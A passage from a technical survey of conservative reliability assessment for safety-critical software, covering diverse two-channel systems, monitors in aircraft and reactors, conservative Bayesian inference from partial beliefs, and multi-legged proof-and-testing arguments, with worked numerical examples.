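P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for pfd_A and pnp_B when there is no shared error.

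If P_A = 10⁻³, P_B = 10⁻² and C = 10⁻⁴, the product of the two channel figures is 10⁻⁵, but the bound is 10⁻⁴ + 0.9999 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Shared errors account for about 91% of the bound. In the next table, P_A stays at 10⁻³ while P_B and C vary.

| C | Bound if P_B = 10⁻² | Bound if P_B = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

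When C is 10⁻⁴, a tenfold better proof of B improves the result by only 8%. The 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ in the middle row is Littlewood and Rushby's example, and the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ beside it is the textbook chapter's.

C also includes the possibility that the developers misunderstood what the system must do, which Rushby left out of his 2009 calculation. If an engineer gives both of the pressure vessel's channels a limit of 8 bar when the hot vessel can hold only 6, that error belongs in C. So does ice in a pipe that feeds both sensors. A soundness bug in the checker that accepted B's proof belongs in pnp_B, because A does not rely on that proof.

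Littlewood and Rushby thought that an assessor could plausibly put shared errors at 10⁻⁷, since the two channels have little in common beyond a few top-level safety requirements. They still recommended 10⁻⁵, to allow for any remaining dependence between the beliefs. They based this value on British convention rather than measurement. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear plants sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ for faults common to several channels.

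It also limits what the architecture can achieve. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would stay just above 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that either claims of ultra-high reliability deserve suspicion, or C is too crude because it combines real shared errors with mere dependence between beliefs.

It is also doubtful that C captures all the dependence. Littlewood and Rushby maintain that the difficulty of particular demands should not link the two beliefs, because a failure of A concerns one demand while perfection concerns them all. But Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later wrote that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, and so lower an assessor's confidence in B. This seems right, because a team that finds a problem hard is more likely to make mistakes in both channels, even if no single mistake affects both.

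### Monitors and false alarms

Unlike a reactor, an aircraft in flight cannot shut down. In a monitored architecture, channel A runs continuously while a simple verified monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems stop using A's output and take over its job. Some AI safety proposals give a verified gatekeeper the same role as the monitor.

A monitor can fail by missing a real problem or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. A one-out-of-two system has the second problem too, since either channel can shut down a reactor needlessly. In the monitored version only the monitor can raise a false alarm, so the designers introduce this risk when they add it. Littlewood and Rushby bound the total risk per hour, with symbols simplified here, by

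c₁ × (m₁ + f × p₁) + c₂ × (m₂ + g × p₂).

In the first half, c₁ is the cost of a missed failure, f is the hourly failure rate of channel A, and p₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. In the second half, c₂ is the cost of a false alarm, p₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise one, and g is the hourly rate of false alarms if it can. m₁ and m₂ are the rates of missed failures and false alarms that come from parts A and the monitor share, such as sensors.

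Suppose A fails once in 100,000 hours, p₁ and p₂ are both 10⁻³, an imperfect monitor raises a false alarm every thousand hours, and shared parts add 10⁻⁹ per hour to each half. The monitor cuts the rate of dangerous failures from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a factor of about 900. But false alarms occur at about 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly ninety times as often as missed failures. If the two are equally harmful, the total risk falls only tenfold. If a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a missed failure, the monitor has no benefit.

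Littlewood and Rushby estimate that, without any evidence about g, p₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ unless false alarms do little harm. If realistic tests of the monitor supported a g of about 10⁻³, p₂ would only need to be about 10⁻³. Littlewood and Rushby think C is unnecessary here, because a monitor that checks a few safety properties is so unlike the channel it watches that an assessor's beliefs about the two can be independent. Parts that the two channels share remain a concern. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident off Western Australia because of a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data, and that software had no diverse backup.

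Two aircraft incidents show how much the choice of what to monitor matters. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of pumping fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier could not send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this rule to prevent false alarms. They recommend monitoring a property taken from the safety case, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks. Monitoring that distribution would have triggered an alarm much earlier in the flight.

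In the other incident, in May 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a bus reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

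Littlewood and Rushby do not count what happened on Flight 903 as a failure of the monitor, because the monitor met its requirement exactly. They argue that perfection is the wrong measure of whether a monitored property matches the event it stands for, because the match may be good on one occasion and poor on another. This is reasonable, but it means p₂ can be zero for a monitor that endangers an aircraft. Their formula has no separate term for a badly chosen property, so an assessor has to add one.

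### Asking less of the assessor

A value for C is hard to defend. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013), Littlewood and Povyakalo ask the assessor only for separate beliefs about the two channels, and assume the worst about how those beliefs are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the resulting rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pfd_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pnp_B is below 10⁻². If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷. By the union bound, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷.

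The same beliefs say very little about the chance of failure on the next demand, which could be as high as 5%. In the worst case the two doubts coincide, so that there is a 5% chance that A fails on every demand and B is imperfect. The bound on the average is usually close to the smaller of the two doubts. It improves greatly if the assessor can rule out extreme values. With certainty that pfd_A is no worse than 10⁻³ and pnp_B no worse than 10⁻¹, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula gives about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. (Their worked example gives 10⁻⁵ because of an arithmetical slip.)

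They also justify the habit of multiplying deliberately pessimistic figures. For a channel A and a possibly perfect channel B, the product of the two averages is a safe bound if the assessor first raises each average by one standard deviation. With averages of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and standard deviations as large as the averages, the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the standard deviations are four times the averages, it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

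Another of their theorems is wrong. It bounds the probability of failure at 2 × 10⁻⁶ for an assessor who holds the two 95% beliefs above and is also certain that each average is no larger than the corresponding claim. But suppose the assessor assigns a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the case where A fails on every demand and B is certain to be imperfect. In the rest of the 5% of cases where each claim is false, the true value is only just above the claim. Both averages then meet the theorem's condition, yet the probability of failure is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. The corresponding theorem in Zhao and colleagues uses a different formula, which gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for nearly the same beliefs.

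None of these results covers systems with two complex channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo developed a separate method for that case. It starts from the assessor's probability that the channels' failures are "not worse than independence".

### Replacing perfection with near-perfection

Perfection may be too strong a claim, which is why Strigini and Povyakalo also allowed for software that is almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues had found in earlier work that, if an assessor's prior beliefs are sparse enough, even an infinite run of successes may not raise the probability of perfection in the worst case. They therefore call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is below some small number ε. If pnqp_B is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

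P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pnqp_B) + pfd_A × pnqp_B.

Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's result. The first term is approximately ε, not ε times pfd_A, because a quasi-perfect B might fail on exactly the demands on which A fails.

The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest making it small enough that a quasi-perfect channel would probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor with two demands a year over fifty years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure. But with pfd_A = 10⁻³ and pnqp_B = 10⁻², that ε produces a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the corresponding bound for perfection. An ε of 10⁻⁷ reduces the bound to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. An ε small enough to make failure unlikely over the channel's lifetime may still be too large to support a strong claim about the pair.

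In return, the weaker claim lets an assessor learn from testing. In one example, ε is 10⁻⁶, and the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 95% confident that at least 22% of the programs B's developers might have written are perfect. The 22% comes loosely from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 versions never failed. The next table gives the 85% confidence bound on the system's pfd after B has run without failure.

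| Failure-free demands on B | Using perfection | Using quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The figures in the perfection column hardly change because the worst imperfect program fails too rarely for any test to expose. Under quasi-perfection, the worst program that still counts as bad has a pfd just above 10⁻⁶, and ten million demands would almost certainly reveal it. The gain is slight at 100,000 demands, but Zhao and colleagues expect a benefit with more demands, for example more than 1/ε, which is a million here. If the assessor starts with the more favourable belief that 90% of the possible programs are perfect, the original method gives the better bound at 100,000 demands. Both bounds are conservative, so an assessor can calculate both and use the lower one.

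A reviewer of the paper doubted that any of this would help in practice, because assessors who refuse to state a full probability distribution, especially when they might face legal consequences, may be just as reluctant to state two or three points on it. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the task remains difficult, but they thought these few beliefs were the minimum needed to derive a usable claim. They replied that an assessor who cannot supply them should not make a claim.

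## Conservative Bayesian inference from partial beliefs

Bayes' theorem needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible range of the pfd before testing starts. An assessor can rarely defend more than one or two points of that distribution, such as "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵". Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only those few beliefs, which the assessor fixes before seeing any test results. The analyst then considers every prior distribution that agrees with them, updates each one on the results, and reports the least favourable answer. Any full prior that agreed with the stated beliefs would therefore have given an answer at least as favourable as the one reported.

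### One belief and no tests

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, examined reasoning from the licensing of Sizewell B. The reactor's primary protection system was originally supposed to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. At one stage the argument seems to have been that people were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as the true value.

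To test such an argument, suppose an assessor has a doubt x about the claim that the pfd is below y. The prior then has a probability of 1 − x somewhere between 0 and y, and a probability of x somewhere between y and 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is the mean of the distribution. The mean is largest when each portion sits at the top of its range, with 1 − x at y and x at 1:

worst expected pfd = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

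For x = 0.01 and y = 10⁻⁵, the worst case is 0.01001, almost all of which comes from the 1% doubt. An assessor who is 99% sure of 10⁻⁵ therefore cannot safely claim even 10⁻³, because the worst case is ten times higher.

To justify 10⁻³ with the same y, the assessor would need 99.901% confidence. With a claim of 10⁻⁴, the assessor would need 99.91%. The required confidence cannot fall below 99.9%, whatever the claim, because the worst case is never smaller than x. Alternatively, the assessor could keep the 99% confidence and also be certain that the pfd is no worse than about 0.099. This cap is a fall-back argument of the kind described earlier. It is very modest, since a system with a pfd of 0.099 would have only a 0.5% chance of passing fifty tests.

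### What failure-free demands add

After a single success, a pfd of exactly 1 is impossible, so the worst prior has to change. Bishop and colleagues proved that it still consists of two points. The larger portion stays at y, while the doubtful portion x moves to some value z below 1. If z were large, the tests would probably have revealed it, and if z were tiny, it would do little harm. When x and y are small, the doubtful portion adds roughly x × z(1 − z)ⁿ to the expected pfd after n successes. This is greatest at z = 1/(n + 1), where it comes to about x/(e(n + 1)), with e ≈ 2.718. The worst expected pfd is then approximately

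y + x/(e(n + 1)).

The next table gives the exact values that Bishop and colleagues calculated for an assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 5 × 10⁻⁴.

| Failure-free demands | Worst expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 × 10⁻² |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first success removes more than two thirds of the risk, and fifty successes remove nearly all of the part that came from doubt. But the risk never falls below 5 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor has not specified how the pfd is distributed below y, so the worst-case prior puts no probability there.

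### Adding a chance of perfection

Bishop and colleagues considered asking experts for a second, smaller claim, but people are poor at judging the extreme tails of distributions. They thought an expert would be more comfortable saying that a simple, verified system may be completely right than saying that a complex one is certainly wrong but fails extremely rarely.

Suppose the assessor gives perfection a prior probability of θ and says nothing else. As Strigini and Povyakalo had found for predictions of survival, the worst case puts the remaining 1 − θ at a single value z. Perfect software passes n tests for certain, and imperfect software passes them with probability (1 − z)ⁿ, so the expected pfd afterwards is

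(1 − θ) × z(1 − z)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ].

Leaving out the second term of the denominator can only make the result larger. The rest is again greatest at z = 1/(n + 1), which gives the approximate bound

expected pfd ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × e × (n + 1)).

For θ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, this is 0.111/27,186, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The uniform prior, which has no probability at zero, gives 1/(n + 2), or about 10⁻⁴, after the same tests. For the valve controller, 10,000 simulated surges would take a week. Supporting 10⁻⁴ with θ = 0.9 would take only about 400 surges, which can be run in less than seven hours.

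| Prior probability of perfection | Approximate bound after 10,000 demands | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Even a 10% belief in perfection gives a worst case close to the uniform prior's estimate. An assessor with no belief at all gets no bound, because the prior could then put the pfd at 0.999 with certainty, and no number of successes would change that.

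The two kinds of belief can also be combined. With 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 successes, the worst-case expected pfd is 5.04 × 10⁻⁴. If 90 of those 99 percentage points are a belief in perfection, this worst case falls to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

All these figures are for a single demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against compounding them over a system's lifetime, because the worst-case prior is different for the chance of surviving many demands.

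### Whether tests can make perfection more probable

The rule for two-channel systems needs a probability of perfection, so an assessor would like testing to raise that probability. Bishop and colleagues calculated it with the prior that is worst for the pfd, which is not the worst prior for perfection, and concluded that enough successes would bring it arbitrarily close to 1. With θ = 0.9, 99% confidence in 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 successes, they obtained a probability of perfection of 0.937.

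Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, found the correct worst case. Besides the portion θ at zero, its prior has 1 − x − θ just above zero and x at y. Tests can gradually eliminate the portion at y, but they cannot distinguish a perfect program from one whose pfd is just above zero. The lowest possible probability of perfection after n successes is

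θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ).

In the example this is 0.904, so the tests have added almost no confidence. If y is 10⁻³ instead, 10,000 successes raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.909, and even infinitely many would raise it no further.

Zhao and colleagues responded by "pruning" the set of priors, removing distributions that no reasonable assessor would hold. They argued that nobody normally believes there is a 20% chance that a program's pfd is exactly 0.1234, though they allowed exceptions for specific known hazards such as leap seconds, which have caused synchronisation failures. They therefore required the distribution over pfds above zero to be smooth and to rule out no value. As an illustration, they used the beta family, a standard set of curves on the range from 0 to 1. This hardly helped, because the worst curves were U-shaped, with infinite density at both ends. When they removed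 the U-shaped curves as well, the probability of perfection after 10,000 successes rose to 0.98.

That number can be derived from the worst remaining curve, which appears to be the one under which an imperfect program's pfd exceeds p with probability (1 − p)ᵇ. The assessor believes that an imperfect program has a pfd above 10⁻³ with probability 0.01/0.1, so (0.999)ᵇ = 0.1 and b is about 2,301. Such a program passes n tests with probability b/(b + n), which is 0.187 for n = 10,000. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the program is perfect is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.187), or about 0.98.

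Zhao and colleagues made no strong claim for the beta family, and they did not know whether requiring a single peak would be enough. It is not enough, because a smooth density can have one peak and still be a narrow spike beside zero with a thin, flat tail. If the spike holds about 9% of the prior probability and the tail puts 1% above 10⁻³, the probability of perfection after 10,000 successes is 0.909 again. The improvement to 0.98 therefore comes from the shape of the beta curves. To claim it, an assessor needs a reason to think that nearly perfect programs are rare compared with perfect ones, and successful tests cannot provide one. Claiming only quasi-perfection avoids this difficulty because the spike then counts as a success.

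### Evidence from earlier products

Manufacturers often point to their record with earlier products. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, worked out how strongly such a record supports a claim of perfection. They treat a development process as a source of programs and define its perfection rate as the fraction of those programs that are perfect. The evidence is that k earlier products, made by the same process for similar problems, have each handled n demands without failure.

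A product can pass n demands because it is perfect or because it is imperfect but lucky or reliable. Let R be the fraction of all the process's products that are imperfect and still pass. All k products pass with probability

(perfection rate + R)ᵏ.

With this formula, the assessor does not have to describe how the pfds of imperfect products are distributed, but it also shows the weakness of the evidence, which depends only on the sum. When the assessor states one belief about each quantity, a good record increases the worst-case doubt. In one example, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the perfection rate is at least 90%, and after ten flawless products the worst-case doubt is 5.7%. The worst case is a process whose perfection rate is just under 90% and whose imperfect products are all reliable. Its products never visibly fail, so each success makes this process more credible.

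Zhao and colleagues needed seven numbers to get a useful answer. These specify two beliefs about the perfection rate, one belief about R, and an upper limit on R that the assessor is certain of. In the next table, the assessor again starts with a 5% doubt that the perfection rate is at least 90%, and only the limit on R and the number of products vary.

| Certain upper limit on R | Earlier products | Doubt afterwards |
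|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 10 | 2.1% |
| 0.95% | 50 | 0.05% |
| 6% | 10 | 3.5% |
| 6% | 50 | 0.8% |
| 9.99% | 10 | 5.2% |

The 0.95% limit is hard to meet. If the perfection rate were below 90%, more than a tenth of the products would be imperfect, and the assessor would have to be certain that over nine in ten of those would fail within n demands. Zhao and colleagues also doubted that anyone would have fifty comparable products. Their best case is a product line from one company, built by the same team with the same tools and methods.

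They suggest that a regulator and an operator could negotiate using the seven numbers as an agenda. In their example with fifty products, the operator ends with a doubt of 0.05% and a regulator with more cautious beliefs ends with 0.12%. But if the regulator will accept no limit on R below 9.8% as certain, the regulator's doubt is 11%. The two sides would have to spend much of their time on R, the quantity they would find hardest to judge.

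Even a large reduction in doubt about the perfection rate can have little effect on the probability that the next program is perfect. A 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90% supports a probability of 0.855. Raising the confidence to 99.95% increases that probability only to just under 0.9.

The same mathematics applies to one product installed in many plants, where k could be large. The result is then the chance that the product is imperfect in a randomly chosen plant. An assessor cannot multiply this chance by another channel's pfd at one particular plant, so it does not fit the two-channel rule.

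### Evidence from a proof

θ affects the bounds on the pfd more than anything except the number of tests, and for verified software a proof is the natural source of θ. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), analyses how a formal proof can mislead someone who derives θ from it. The thesis assigns separate rates to a prover rejecting a true statement and accepting a false one. Only the rate of false acceptance matters once a proof has succeeded.

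Errors in the formal specification are more varied. In Zhao's example, a program must calculate sin(x) for x between 0 and 2, with an error of at most 5% and no output above 1. If the formal specification allows an error of only 1%, an acceptable program with a 3% error will fail verification, which wastes effort but is not dangerous. If the specification omits the limit of 1, it is incomplete, but this is harmless as long as the program respects the limit. The omission becomes dangerous when the program also lacks the limit, perhaps because the writers of both misread the same document, since even a flawless prover will then accept the faulty program.

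An assessor can put these errors into Bayes' theorem. Let a be the probability that a perfect program obtains an accepted proof, and b the probability that an imperfect one does. Then

odds of perfection after the proof = odds before × a/b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 0.5 before the proof, a is 0.8 and b is 0.02. The proof raises the odds from 1 to 40 and θ to 0.976. After 10,000 successful tests, the worst expected pfd is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ without the proof. This assumes the testers judge each output against what the system really needs to do.

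The value of the proof depends on b, which is at most the probability that the specification permits an imperfect program's error plus the probability that the prover accepts a false statement about such a program. Zhao restricts the analysis to source code and leaves out compilers and operating systems. An assessor of the deployed system has to add the doubt about these and about the environment model separately.

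### A cautious-looking prior can be optimistic

A prior that looks pessimistic can still give optimistic predictions, so choosing one is not a safe substitute for searching for the worst prior. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed this in a 2020 paper about manufacturers replacing a product with a better version. Even if the assessor is certain that the new version is more reliable, using the old product's distribution as the prior can give an optimistic prediction once the new version has passed some tests.

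An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the old product's pfd was equally likely to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹. The new version's pfd is unchanged in the good case and falls to 10⁻² in the bad case. The new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor who uses the old distribution thinks a bad product would almost certainly have failed, so they give the bad case almost no weight and expect a pfd of 1.0 × 10⁻³. But with a pfd of 10⁻², the bad case had a 37% chance of passing, and the correct expectation is 3.6 × 10⁻³. The improvement made the bad case less dangerous but also much harder to detect. The same mistake is possible with any product that its maker updates, including a self-driving car.

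### A general solution

Each early result in CBI covered one pattern of beliefs and needed its own proof. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a general version. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and assigns a probability to each. The solution gives the lowest possible probability that, after k successes and r failures, the next m demands will all succeed.

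The worst prior puts each interval's probability at a single point. If the tests produced no failures, there is one critical pfd, and the prior puts each interval's probability as close to it as the interval allows. For a single future demand, and an assessor whose only belief is a probability that the system is perfect, the critical value is about 1/(k + 1), the same z as before. A failure adds a second critical value, and probability moves away from it. The probability on very low pfds then shifts further towards zero, where the observed failure counts most heavily against it.

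Salako and Muhammad measured how many extra demands this caution requires by comparing CBI with the uniform prior. For CBI, they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The table gives the total number of demands, including any failures, that each method needs to support a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands.

| Failures in the tests | Uniform prior | CBI |
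|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

An assessor who cannot defend the rest of the uniform prior needs about ten times as much testing if no tests fail, and between five and six times as much if some do. If the assessor has still fewer beliefs, using only two intervals, and one test fails, no amount of testing is enough, because the worst-case chance of surviving any future demand is zero however many tests succeed.

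### The complaint that nobody holds such priors

No engineer believes that a controller's pfd is either zero or exactly one in 10,001, so critics can fairly ask why a safety decision should depend on a prior that the assessor would reject. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the probabilities stated at the start, and that the worst prior is only one distribution consistent with them. They also defend a survival probability of zero against the complaint that it is too pessimistic, arguing that it shows which unfavourable possibilities the evidence has not ruled out. As the assessor states more beliefs, the intervals shrink and the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

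Zhao and colleagues made a related point in 2015. An assessor who finds the worst prior absurd must hold some further belief that it violates, and can state that belief and have it included in the analysis. The assessor has to state it before the tests, because ruling out priors afterwards to avoid an embarrassing answer would corrupt the method.

These replies are sound, but they shift the difficulty to the choice of extra belief, which has to be true as well as natural. The single-peak example shows that a natural belief may contribute nothing. CBI is also conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified. It treats the stated numbers as exact, so an assessor who claims θ = 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.5 will report a pfd about seven times too low. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting assessors give a range for each probability, and CBI would then use the worst end of each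 range.

### Doubt about the independence of tests

Every formula so far assumes that test results are independent for a given pfd. Testers can arrange this by drawing each demand separately and restarting the software, but in operation similar demands often come in batches. If ice blocks the pipe to the valve's sensor, the controller will fail on every surge until the thaw.

In papers published in 2023 and 2024, Salako and Zhao applied CBI to Jerome Klotz's model, in which a failure on one demand can change the chance of failure on the next. Suppose the pfd is 10⁻³ and each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Failures come in runs of ten on average, and a new run starts about once in 10,000 demands. The system has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 demands in a row, compared with 5% if demands were independent and the pfd were the same. That 5% figure is why such a record counts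 as good evidence under the rule of three.

An assessor who cannot exclude this kind of clustering can treat its strength as another unknown and take the worst case over it. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the conservative results significantly. The remedy is again to add a belief, this time about how strongly failures cluster, but a long failure-free record gives almost no information about that.

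## Combining proof and testing in multi-legged arguments

More tests cannot remove a doubt about an assumption that all the tests share, such as the independence of demands, but a different kind of argument might. An engineer who has doubts about both a proof and a set of tests can use them together to support one claim. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument, in which each leg is a line of argument with its own evidence and assumptions. It resembles installing two protection systems in one plant, except that a second leg changes only how confident people can be in the claim.

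British standards have recommended such arguments since at least the 1990s. Def Stan 00-55, a defence standard for safety-critical software, suggested one leg of logical proof and one of statistical testing. Its companion, Def Stan 00-56, recommended two different legs but, as Bishop and colleagues note, gave no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood found no formal theory behind the practice and proposed a tentative one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), a later version of *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003).

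### What one leg leaves in doubt

Suppose the valve controller passes 4,603 test demands, and the claim is that its pfd is below 10⁻³. Even if the usual assumptions hold (independent, representative demands and no missed failures), there is still a 1% chance that the claim is false. Let α be this statistical doubt, and let p be the probability that an assumption is wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever an assumption is wrong, which gives

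doubt in the claim ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

If α and p are both 1%, the doubt is about 2%. Further successful tests reduce α towards zero but do not change p, so the bound never falls below p. For a proof, α is zero because a valid proof from true assumptions guarantees its conclusion. The doubt is then p, the probability that the specification or another assumption is wrong. A second leg is useful if it still holds when the first leg's assumptions are wrong.

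### The arithmetic of two legs

Suppose each of two legs has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that one sound leg is enough to guarantee the claim. The claim can then be false only if both legs are unsound. If they fail independently, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If whatever undermines one leg always undermines the other, the probability is 5%, the same as with one leg.

Real legs usually share some of their doubt. Let c = 1% be the chance of an error that undermines both, such as a wrong specification that the testers also use. Let d be the chance of a separate error in each leg. Each leg's total doubt is still 5%, so (1 − c)(1 − d) = 0.95 and d is about 4.04%. The doubt that remains with both legs is

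c + (1 − c)d² ≈ 0.01 + 0.0016 ≈ 1.2%.

The shared error accounts for 86% of this doubt. Adding a third leg with the same weaknesses would reduce the total only to about 1.0%, whereas halving the shared doubt would reduce the total to about 0.7%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood made the same kind of calculation with the statistical doubt included. In the next table, each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being wrong, and α is 10% for a testing leg. By itself, a testing leg leaves a doubt of 19% and a proof leaves 10%. (The 5.5% and 10% in the last column are not in their paper but follow from their formula.)

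| Chance that both legs' assumptions are wrong | Doubt with two testing legs | Doubt with a proof and a testing leg |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as if independent) | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% (always wrong together) | 19% | 10% |

The results for two testing legs are poor partly because the formula leaves out the extra confidence from a second set of test results when both sets of assumptions hold. With a proof leg and a testing leg, the claim is in doubt only if the proof's assumptions are wrong, and the tests may still support it in that case.

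Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that anyone could justify the top row. Engineers who discover that their tests misrepresented real operation have reason to doubt their specification too, much as a failure of one channel can lower confidence in the other. One could choose assumptions that are unlikely to be wrong together, but this probably means assuming less in each leg and collecting more evidence to compensate. They also cited a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overstated the accuracy of their results for more than a century, even though rival laboratories checked them.

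The two legs also depend on each other through their evidence. One relevant failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection, however good the proof looked. The tests might still support the weaker claim, since one failure and 6,635 successes are enough to claim a pfd below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. But a regulator might not accept that. Littlewood and Wright (2007) say in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that in the British nuclear industry any test failure would be unacceptable, whatever the statistics implied.

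### A network for proof and testing

Bloomfield and Littlewood's formulas keep the probability of a wrong assumption fixed when the evidence arrives. In reality, a test result can change what an assessor thinks of the test. Littlewood and Wright allowed for this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each has a probability that depends on the ones before it. It has six nodes:

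| Node | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | Nothing else in the network |
| Is the test oracle correct? | Specification |
| The system's true pfd | Specification |
| Does verification succeed? | Specification and pfd |
| Do the tests run without failure? | Oracle and pfd |
| Does the assessor accept the claim? | Verification and test outcomes |

The oracle is what testers use to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The assessor supplies twelve numbers. Three give the chances that the specification and the oracle are right or wrong, separately and together. Six describe the likely probability of failure on demand (pfd), including the chance of perfection, when the specification is correct and when it is incorrect. Two are the verifier's error rates, and the last is the number of tests.

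Under two deliberately pessimistic rules, every system passes verification against a wrong specification and passes tests judged by a wrong oracle. The assessor must also believe that a wrong specification makes a high pfd more likely.

The next table gives the doubt that the pfd is below 10⁻³ after a successful verification and 4,602 successful tests. The verifier errs 10% of the time in each direction when the specification is correct, and the specification and oracle are more likely to be wrong together than if their errors were independent.

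| Prior confidence in the specification, and in the oracle | Verification only | Testing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

Adding verification to testing helps only slightly. In the top row, the product of the two single-leg doubts is 0.9%, but the network gives a doubt of 6.2%. Part of the gap comes from a 10% prior chance that the specification and oracle are both wrong. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 4%, and Littlewood and Wright's formula would give a doubt of 3.2%, still about four times the product. Each single-leg doubt already reflects the assessor's initial belief that the system was probably good, so multiplying them counts that belief twice.

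In another example, the verifier never errs and the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is certain to be wrong in those cases.

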